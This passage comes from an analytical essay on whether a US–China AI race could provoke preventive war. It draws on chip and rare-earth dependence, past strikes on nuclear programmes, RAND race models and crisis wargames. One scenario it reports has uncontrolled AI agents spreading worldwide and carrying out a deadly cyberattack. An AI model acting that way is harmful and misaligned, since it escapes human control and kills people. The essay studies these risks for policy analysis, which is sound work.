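Some invented numbers show how large the effect might be. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the laggard has 20. In peacetime the leader adds 100 units a year and the laggard adds 15, of which it makes 10 at home. If Taiwan's factories stop, the leader can still get a fifth of its usual supply from elsewhere and the laggard keeps its domestic production. Two years later they would stand as follows:

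| Case | Leader | Laggard | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 300 | 50 | 6 to 1 |
| Factories lost | 140 | 40 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Factories lost, but half the leader's supply comes from elsewhere | 200 | 40 | 5 to 1 |
| Factories lost, and sanctions halve the laggard's own production | 140 | 30 | 4.7 to 1 |

Attacking Taiwan narrows the leader's advantage, but the laggard remains far behind and has less computing power than it would have had in peace. The leader's advantage in new chips shrinks to 2 to 1, but its overall advantage stays larger because of its existing stock of chips, which an attack on Taiwan can't remove.

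The timing of AI progress matters even more. If a decisive system needs 200 units, the leader would have them in one year in peacetime but would need five years without Taiwan. A four-year delay might tempt a desperate government to attack. If the system needs only 120 units, the leader would have them in about ten weeks in peacetime and in a year without Taiwan, so an attack would delay it by less than ten months. If 100 units are enough, the leader already has them and an attack would cause no delay. The case for attacking Taiwan is therefore weaker if timelines are very short, because the leader may already own the chips it needs, or very long, because everybody has time to build factories elsewhere. The temptation is greatest if governments expect the decisive system in perhaps two to five years and think it will need far more chips than anyone has today.

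Even then, the laggard would be starting a war with a nuclear power and would still be behind, though by less. Delaying the leader is worthwhile only if the laggard can use the time, for example because its chip industry is about to grow quickly or it has a good chance of stealing better algorithms. The laggard must also expect its own data centres to survive the war.

### If the United States needs Taiwan more

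The same dependence gives Washington a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. In the earlier auction example, the stronger country would accept at most a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. If losing Taiwan's chips made backing down four times as bad, it should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. American threats would become more believable, which ought to discourage an invasion.

It could also make a crisis more dangerous once it began. Beijing already cares a great deal about Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, so AI could make the island like Berlin, Fearon's example of a prize both sides cared about intensely. A firmer American commitment might also look to Beijing like a decision to keep Taiwan separate permanently, which could push it to act even if it had no interest in levelling the AI race.

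Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips so that it depends less on Taiwan. That would reduce the gain from attacking Taiwan's factories, as the third case in the table shows, and give Washington less reason to fight for the island. A Chinese government that mainly wants Taiwan should then be content to wait until America needs it less, but if its main aim is to slow American AI, it would have to act before the new American factories open. Both points still seem some way off. TSMC has promised five more factories in Arizona, but Haver Analytics notes that the company's most advanced research and trial production remain in Taiwan.

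### Rare earths

China has its own economic weapon in rare earths, 17 metals whose uses include the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths that go into magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

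China has used this position mostly in response to American measures. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which aren't rare earths but go into chips and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely took this as retaliation for new chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it announced much broader controls, which also covered goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, similar to the powers the United States had long claimed over foreign chips.

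Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce later that month, and China suspended the October controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. China never lifted the licence requirement for the original seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and it still bars its suppliers from exporting to American military users.

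This leverage probably makes war less likely in the short run, because it lets China respond to chip controls without using force. Japan had nothing comparable in 1941. Each side can also hurt the other enough to make a truce worth keeping. But the truce now runs for only two months at a time, and on Copeland's theory a supply that might stop in January gives little reason for restraint. The leverage will also shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, which could give Beijing a reason to use it early. The United States could come to fear a cut-off too, particularly if it needed the magnets to replace missiles during a war.

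### Safety or provocation?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a wider lead is safer. If American companies are two years ahead instead of seven months, they can spend a year on testing and still come first. A country that can preserve a monopoly on AGI by refusing to sell chips also has less need to attack its rivals.

Matthew Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, considers a different use of controls in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*. He asks whether the United States and its allies should withhold chipmaking tools and design software so that China has to keep importing chips, a supply it could lose by going to war. He acknowledges that this could be costly. It also works only if China keeps buying foreign chips, and Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it sees the danger of relying on them.

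Critics reply that controls create the fear they are supposed to guard against. Phenomenal World (2023) argued soon after the first controls that they would raise tensions over Taiwan. The bargaining model gives this some support. The controls are meant to make China lose ground in AI, so if they work well, they could strengthen its motive to attack. They do much less to limit its ability to attack, since China doesn't need the latest chips to fire missiles at a data centre or blockade an island.

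How soon transformative AI arrives affects both arguments. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* says the value of the controls depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. If it takes a decade, China may be self-sufficient by then, and the controls will have helped it get there while perhaps making Taiwan less secure. A short timeline strengthens the case for controls but also makes them more provocative, because an embargo does the most harm when the target has no time to replace what it loses.

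If chip controls make AI development safer, the gap between American and Chinese systems should widen after the controls tighten, and American companies should use some of the extra time to be careful. If the companies race just as hard with a long lead as with a short one, the safety argument fails even if the controls hold China back. If the controls provoke China, its military pressure on Taiwan should tend to rise when Washington tightens them and fall when Washington eases them. Washington eased the controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November, which offers a first test of whether they provoke China. The test is imperfect because little more than a week after the November rule, Washington also announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, and any Chinese response could be to either.

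A government that intended to stop Taiwan's production would also want to import as many chips as possible first. China has instead held back imports of the H200, which suggests that it has no such plan for the near future. This is only modest evidence, because the chips are in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory, and Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time.

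## How often have states attacked to stop a rival's rise?

Many leaders have feared a rival's growth, but they have seldom started a war for that reason alone. In *Preventive War* (2011), the political scientist Jack Levy writes that he can think of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. States have attacked nuclear programmes more often. Those attacks are the closest precedent for an attack on an AI project, because the attacker feared a technology that its rival hadn't finished building.

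### Attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) collects every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. A later survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks. Most took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies raided a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The survey describes only two attacks, both by Israel, as coming without warning. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* extends the record to 2023 and finds that attacks have become more frequent overall, though there are few cases.

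A state is more likely to attack another country's nuclear plants if the two have fought before and if the other country is authoritarian. According to Fuhrmann, Israel left Algeria's plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. No democracy without nuclear weapons has suffered such an attack, although several considered building a bomb. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and only China is authoritarian, so by these standards the United States is more likely to attack China's AI programme than China is to attack the American one.

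But China is also far stronger than Iraq or Syria. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub (2017) argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than its rival, because the balance of power affects how certain that state is of winning and how much damage it would suffer in a war. He doesn't think the period when a rising state catches up with and overtakes its rival is especially dangerous.

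Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation does not deter attacks on nuclear programmes. Other researchers have reproduced Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for the effect of past violence from the original data and code, so the arithmetic seems sound. However, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether nuclear retaliation would deter. It also covers attacks that leaders merely considered, and a government may plan an attack quite seriously before the likely consequences put it off. Fuhrmann's survey has several examples:

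| Country that considered attacking | Target | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa's Y Plant | The United States didn't agree to help |
| Libya, after 1981 | Israel's Dimona plant | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest |
| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States, 1994 | North Korea's nuclear plants | The military cost, and then a diplomatic agreement |

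Indira Gandhi approved the Indian plan, but her government dropped it at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the attack could well have started a war with Pakistan. By contrast, Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq killed eleven people. The attacks that went ahead may look fairly safe because leaders called off the ones most likely to cause a war.

### Sixteen power transitions

The best-known figures on rising powers come from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), compiled by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's project. It lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them, or 75 per cent, ended in war, but it would be naive to treat that share as the probability of war between the United States and China.

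The sample is too small to support such a precise figure. Even if the sixteen cases were a random sample of all power transitions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. They are not a random sample, and *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) criticises how Allison chose them, his unclear definitions and his omission of other causes of war. If historians pay more attention to transitions that ended in war, the list will miss peaceful ones. Adding twenty peaceful cases would lower the rate to a third. Researchers at New York University who re-examined the project found that it never formally defines "rising power" or "ruling power", which makes it hard to tell which cases the list should have included.

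The list also combines preventive wars with wars that the rising power started. In the second case, France feared the growing power of the Habsburgs and encouraged its allies to invade Habsburg lands, which is fairly close to prevention. In the next two, the rising power attacked. The Ottoman sultan Suleiman invaded Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna three years later, and Sweden's king Gustavus Adolphus landed in Germany in 1630. So we can't use the list to work out how often a declining state attacks first, even if every case belongs on it.

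Scholars with better data haven't settled this either. Levy discusses the problem in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Steve Chan's book criticising Allison. A. F. K. Organski, who founded the study of power transitions, thought in 1958 that the rising state attacks before it overtakes its rival. He and Jacek Kugler later concluded from more cases that it attacks afterwards. Levy says the rising state would do better to wait until it is stronger, while the declining state has a reason to strike before then. Chan also worries that talk of a trap will lead governments to behave as though they were in one. Talk of a decisive AI race could have the same effect.

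### Germany and the year 1917

According to Levy, German generals in 1914 were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. But Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, and the generals feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together. Germany therefore had a few years in which it still expected to win a war against both, and the crisis over Serbia came during those years.

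Levy writes that German leaders wanted war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so they could shift the blame. Fearon's milder reading is that they hoped Russia would back down. Russia took a fairly hard line, though one might have expected it to avoid trouble until its reforms were complete. Levy suggests in the roundtable that concern for reputation and alliances can make a rising power behave this way.

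A deadline like 1917 gives a worried government a reason to act soon if it trusts the date. Progress on Russia's railways could be predicted from track and timetables. Forecasts of transformative AI vary so widely that a cautious general staff would struggle to name the last year in which it could safely go to war. If forecasters agreed on a single near date, the situation would be more like 1914.

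Britain faced a similar rise in the 1930s but chose appeasement. It expected Germany's lead in armaments to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for its choice, since a country that expects to catch up benefits from delaying a war. Britain and France also chose not to use force in 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland. Scott Silverstone, whose research Levy describes, argues that their leaders feared a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home and lead to an unstable peace even if they won. Many people have since wished that they had fought then, but nobody in 1936 could know how much worse the later war would be.

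### The end of the American monopoly

The United States is the only country that has had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and it did not go to war to keep it. This counts against Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, although it is only one case.

Part of the reason was that the Soviet bomb came sooner than the United States expected. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. The United States still had many more bombs for several years afterwards, and some prominent Americans called for a preventive strike. NSC-68, a major policy paper of 1950, rejected the idea. It argued that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. President Eisenhower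 raised the possibility again in his 1953 letter to Dulles, but by early 1955 official policy ruled out preventive war.

American politics also discouraged preventive war. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Americans would support very bold action only if they were very angry or frightened, and that a sudden rise in an enemy's capability wouldn't frighten them enough. An elected leader also faces the political consequences of a war at once, but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor. These restraints can weaken, however. Silverstone describes the 2003 Iraq war as potentially the first preventive war that a democracy had fought.

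American officials also debated whether to attack China's nuclear program. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. A State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the military balance. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. Fuhrmann adds that American officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe.

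American leaders had the means to attack in both cases, but they didn't expect a rival's first bombs to leave them helpless, because their own bombs would still work. A government that believed a rival's AI would disable its own nuclear forces would expect to lose far more by waiting than American leaders did in 1949 or 1964.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel first sought a partner for an attack on Iraq's nuclear programme in 1977, when it approached Iran, but Iran wasn't interested. Days after Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, causing only minor damage. The war had made the reactor more alarming to Iran.

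Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and that Israel would have been lost. In 2007 Israel discovered a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al Kibar in Syria, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because of the political damage. Israel then bombed the reactor alone, and few governments condemned the attack.

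These raids looked attractive because each programme depended on one main facility and the victim had no good way to respond. Israel and the United States agreed that an attack on al Kibar would work, but only Israel felt threatened enough to carry it out. Fuhrmann points out that neither Iraq nor Syria was close to building a weapon.

It is less clear how much time the raid on Iraq gained. By 1991 Iraq had so many nuclear facilities that some escaped American bombing, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. We can't tell from this whether Saddam would have had a bomb sooner without the Israeli attack, but destroying the reactor didn't end his programme.

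### The strikes on Iran

Iran had learned from Iraq's experience. Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz in response. American and Israeli leaders discussed an attack for years without carrying one out.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later with strikes on the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Early estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to nearly two years, according to the Pentagon. It was unclear what had happened to about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting.

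The peace didn't last, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. Whatever caused that war, the strikes of 2025 had not ended the conflict between the two countries.

The Iranian case shows that leaders who feel threatened enough will attack even a dispersed and well-protected programme. They may also accept retaliation against their own cities and bases, although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The case also shows how limited the gain can be. Levy argues that a strike may not be worth the risk if the victim can rebuild within a few years, and even the Pentagon estimated that Iran's programme had been set back by less than that.

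### Secret programmes and mistaken attacks

Governments can usually see only part of what a rival is doing. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that this uncertainty can lead to preventive attacks. If everyone can see a state's military build-up, the threat of a preventive attack should deter the state from starting it, and peace prevails. If the build-up might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence.

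A numerical example shows how a government could attack by mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and its spies would discover such a programme 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 29 per cent. Suppose the programme would do the government 10 units of harm if it succeeded, while an attack would do it 2 units of harm and be sure to stop the programme. The expected harm is then 2.9 units from waiting and 2 from attacking, so the government attacks, and about seven times in ten there is no programme. If the spies would discover a programme 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to 9 per cent, and the government would not attack.

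The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the obvious real example. American leaders used fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to justify it, but inspectors later found no active nuclear programme.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models how suspicion develops over time. One state works on a bomb while a rival tracks its progress with imperfect intelligence. Unless they reach a deal, the rival attacks once the bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the rival notices, so the rival may attack in time, attack by mistake, or be surprised by a finished bomb, as American intelligence was by the Soviet bomb in 1949. Israel's raids fit the model less well, because neither target was close to a bomb. Israel may have attacked early because it expected the programmes to become harder to stop.

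Better monitoring should prevent some mistaken attacks, but Bas and Coe warn that it may also encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One likely reason is that a state that trusts its information about a rival can wait before attacking, which lets the rival get closer to a weapon before it is in danger of attack.

### From reactors to data centres

AI development resembles the secret build-up in Debs and Monteiro's theory more than the open one, because outsiders can see the data centres but not the algorithms. The threat of an attack can no longer stop the two main AI powers from starting, because both already have large programmes with ordinary commercial uses. A threat could at most deter the last and most dangerous steps, which outsiders are least likely to see.

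Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a harmless-looking activity. The history of attacks on nuclear facilities suggests that looking harmless gives little protection by itself. Osiraq was attacked even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed a power station that West Germany was helping Iran to build. The possibility of nuclear retaliation is a much better reason to doubt that China or the United States would attack.

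Briefly delaying a rival could be more valuable in an AI race than it was in the race for nuclear weapons. In November 1943 the Allies dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, which they thought the German bomb project needed, but set production back by only a few months, a small gain in a war that lasted years. The United States leads China in AI by about seven months, so a delay of a few months could remove most of its lead. However, several American companies are close to the frontier, and an attack on one would leave the others working. China would have to hit many sites at the same time, and probably repeatedly.

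The comparison is weakest on retaliation. Israel, the United States and their allies mostly attacked countries that could do them limited harm. Fuhrmann's survey contains no case of one nuclear-armed state attacking another to stop its nuclear programme. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's programme in 1969, during a border crisis five years after China tested its first bomb. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the two sides were already in conflict, and the missiles missed by a wide margin.

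A nuclear power may use force short of an attack, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 it blockaded Cuba by sea to make the Soviet Union remove missiles that threatened to change the military balance. Rendall and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. For now, they expect most politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely.

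Nuclear powers have never launched preventive attacks on each other, which is reassuring, but they have had few opportunities. There are perhaps five clear pairs of hostile nuclear states: the United States against each of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea; the Soviet Union against China; and India against Pakistan. Even if each pair had had a one-in-four chance of such an attack, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of seeing none. And as far as we know, none of these governments was convinced that its rival was about to take away its ability to retaliate. The record is therefore good evidence of how nuclear states behave when they expect their deterrent to survive, but very weak evidence of what they would do if they expected to lose it.

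## What have models and simulated crises of an AI race found?

Researchers have little historical evidence of how a nuclear power would react to the prospect of being disarmed by a rival's AI, so some use mathematical models to work out what a government should do given certain beliefs and aims. Others run exercises in which people play governments in a crisis, to see which options they think of and what reasons they give. Neither method can show how likely a war is.

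### A model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models a race between two identical countries. Each country decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by spending less on reducing risks. One country always gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other adopts the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x.

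Speeding up also harms both countries by an amount, c, even if only one of them speeds up. The harm comes from dangers such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers.

The result depends on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's average gain from improving its chance of coming first. If this gain is more than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries speed up although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than c, the race is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, with one stable outcome where both countries hold back and another where both race.

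A change in belief can reverse the result. In a made-up example where A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 per cent, speeding up is worth 24.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one speeds up | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 54 for the faster, 6 for the slower |
| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, a country facing a cautious rival can raise its payoff from 60 to 74 by speeding up, so restraint doesn't last. When c is 30, speeding up would lower its payoff to 54, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does. Restraint can last only if the countries believe that c is above 24.

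Even governments that aren't very worried about safety could see little point in racing if they changed their minds about the prize. With c at 10, mutual restraint becomes stable if they think coming second is worth more than about 67, perhaps because they expect to copy the winner quickly. It also becomes stable if they think a cautious country still has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of coming first.

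Even when mutual restraint is stable, a country needs to trust its rival before it holds back. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, the model implies that restraint is the better choice when

q × c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that speeds up improves its own prospects whatever its rival does, but it adds to the danger only if the rival would otherwise have been careful. For holding back to make sense, a government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of its rival's restraint if c is 30, but only 40 per cent sure if c is 60.

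These results rely on the assumption that a second racing country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. Suppose the harm is 10 if one country races but 40 if both do. Two racing countries would then get 20 each, while a country that gave way would get 26. Each country would want to race only if the other gave way, which game theorists call chicken. A government might try to win by convincing its rival that it would never slow down, which could be dangerous if both tried it.

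The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If the United States thought c was 10 and China thought it was 30, the United States would race whatever China did. China would expect this and race as well, despite being much more worried. Convincing only one government that the race is dangerous may therefore change nothing.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that most people take it for granted that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It accepts that a nuclear arms race is one but denies that the AI race is. In the RAND model, the AI race may or may not be a prisoner's dilemma, depending on payoffs that nobody has measured.

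### What shorter timelines do

In a second version of the model, the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. They also earn something in each round from ordinary progress in AI. If they choose a pace at the start and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when the extra income from careful development in each round is more than

s/(1 − s) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

where s is the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With c at 10, the part in square brackets is 14. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, careful development has to bring in only about 0.7 more a year than haste. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to bring in 14 more. Shorter timelines make restraint much harder in this case.

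But they can have the opposite effect. With c at 30, the part in brackets is −6, so AGI gives the countries a reason to hold back. Suppose haste also brought in 1 extra unit each year until AGI arrived, because companies would sell new products sooner. The countries would then hold back only if AGI had more than about a 14 per cent chance of arriving each year. If the chance were lower, they would race for the immediate profits. In this model, expecting AGI soon makes governments care more about what they think it will bring, whether victory or disaster.

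Countries can also try to enforce restraint by threatening to race permanently if the other side cheats. Like the fear of losing future cooperation, this threat weakens as AGI gets closer, and it is useless if nobody notices the cheating.

These results concern racing, not war, because the countries in the model cannot attack each other. Conflict appears only as one of the dangers included in c, so a government that became more afraid of war would have more reason to slow down. But according to the argument for preventive war, a government that fears fighting a stronger rival later may prefer to fight now.

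### Adding sabotage

Root's model of the United States and China includes hostile acts. In the basic version, economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

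Adding sabotage to the earlier example shows how this can happen (the numbers are invented and are not Root's). Suppose both countries are already racing, c is 10, and each expects a payoff of 50. Sabotaging the other takes 10 off a country's own payoff but raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. If only one country does it, that country gets 56 and the other gets 34. If both do it, their chances are equal again and each gets only 40.

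Sabotage is worthwhile in this example because its benefit of 16 exceeds the 10 a country gives up to carry it out. If the gap between coming first and coming second were 40 instead of 80, the benefit would be only 8 and neither country would attempt it. They would still race, because speeding up would be worth 12. Wonder weapons would widen the gap and make sabotage more attractive. But if sabotage had just a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in which the attacker lost 1,000, the expected loss from sabotage would double to 20 and it would no longer be worthwhile. In the model, countries therefore attack only if they believe that coming first matters a great deal and that an attack is very unlikely to escalate.

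The two RAND models differ on the effect of repetition. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, playing many rounds can make cooperation possible, while Root finds that repetition makes competition worse. One possible reason is that repetition helps only when cheaters can expect to be punished later. If the winner of the race gains weapons that nobody can counter, the loser may never get a chance to punish cheating.

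### Intelligence Rising

The most relevant results from exercises come from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a structured version of the game in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and decides which AI research to pay for, without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then works out the results. The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and the teams advance through a fixed tree of technologies.

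The players often split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the other from deploying its most powerful AI, as the theory of preventive war would predict. This is the closest we have to a direct observation of people turning to force because they were losing an AI race.

This finding is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from the reflections of the game's three senior facilitators, whom an independent expert questioned, so "often" is their impression rather than a measured rate. The game is mainly a teaching tool, meant partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. It also assumes that everyone is trying to build radically transformative AI, so a player who thought the technology was overrated would have little to do.

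Some players may also have used force because the game was about to end. The facilitators say that players sometimes used force before the endgame, mostly over Taiwan, which suggests that the rest of the fighting came near the end. A player who knows that the game is nearly over has little reason to fear retaliation and no reason to save resources. Real governments have to live with the consequences, although a government that expected a rival's AI to end its independence might also see little reason to hold back.

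Other patterns in the games make force look less useful. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so the monopoly that a losing player feared might never have appeared. Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common moves, which fits the idea that a laggard can catch up without a war. Taiwan came up often but didn't decide the outcome. Interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI down without stopping it and made the situation less stable, so a player who attacked Taiwan's factories could end up in a more dangerous race that was only a little slower.

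Good outcomes in the games almost always required some coordination between rivals, but cooperation was difficult. Even when the players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Running the games made the facilitators considerably more worried that fear of AI could lead to a direct military conflict. It also made them more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. That fits the idea that the main obstacle to peace is a commitment problem.

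### The Day After AGI exercises

RAND has run a series of shorter exercises called Day After AGI. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. He says the aim is to prepare for crises, not to predict them. Not all the scenarios concern a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI.

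Each exercise lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players. The players typically act as the most senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. They receive a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend to the president. They then repeat the process after the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

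*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to an AI race. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed what it regards as the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help.

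The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about AGI. Their views on what the first country to reach AGI would gain affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

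In the terms of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the players disagreed about A − B and c, and their advice differed roughly as the model predicts. This suggests that the model captures something about how informed people reason, even though real governments don't calculate payoffs. The model leaves out the concern raised by the advice to bypass normal procedures, which is that those procedures give officials a chance to notice mistakes.

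But the exercise can't show that believing in a first-mover advantage made anyone more aggressive. Players who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to expect such an advantage and to recommend tough measures. The exercise also can't show how China would react, since all the players were on the American side and China's decisions were scripted.

Much of what the players believed about AGI, the subject under study, also came from the script. They didn't have to decide whether Beijing would ever start a crash programme for AGI, because the briefing included its start as a fact. They did question whether the 12-month schedule and the company's claim were technically credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. A real president would have to make the same judgement, probably with advisers who disagreed.

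### Blaming the wrong attacker

Another scenario shows how AI could bring the United States and China close to war even if neither was trying to stop the other's research. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had begun to spread around the world.

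During the first turn, players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should respond assertively to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. If the United States wrongly blamed China, it would therefore prepare for conflict with China when it needed China's help to contain the AI.

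Fear of further attacks also made the players favour more aggressive responses. This is the reasoning behind a pre-emptive attack, and it applies even if nobody expects a decisive strategic advantage. Players in every run suggested investing in the ability to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

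Smith and colleagues give more detail than most about who took part. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts. Only one group consisted entirely of officials. The officials' experience makes their reasoning more informative than that of ordinary volunteers. But the players had to consider the most dangerous possibility, a Chinese attack, without being able to contact Beijing and hear what real Chinese leaders would say.

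### How to test the effect of a belief

An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, argues that a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide as well as in what they decide, particularly if the game is played only once or twice. These exercises have been useful by that standard because they found that people connect a first-mover advantage with tougher measures, may mistake an accident for an attack, and turn to theft as well as force. They do not show how much a belief in short timelines changes the chance of an attack.

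Researchers could test this by giving similar groups the same crisis but changing what the briefing says about AI. Half the groups might be told that most experts expect AGI within a year, and the other half that most expect it in twenty years. Assigning groups at random would address the concern that hawkish players may be drawn to particular forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an established type of wargame that varies conditions in this way to see how decisions change.

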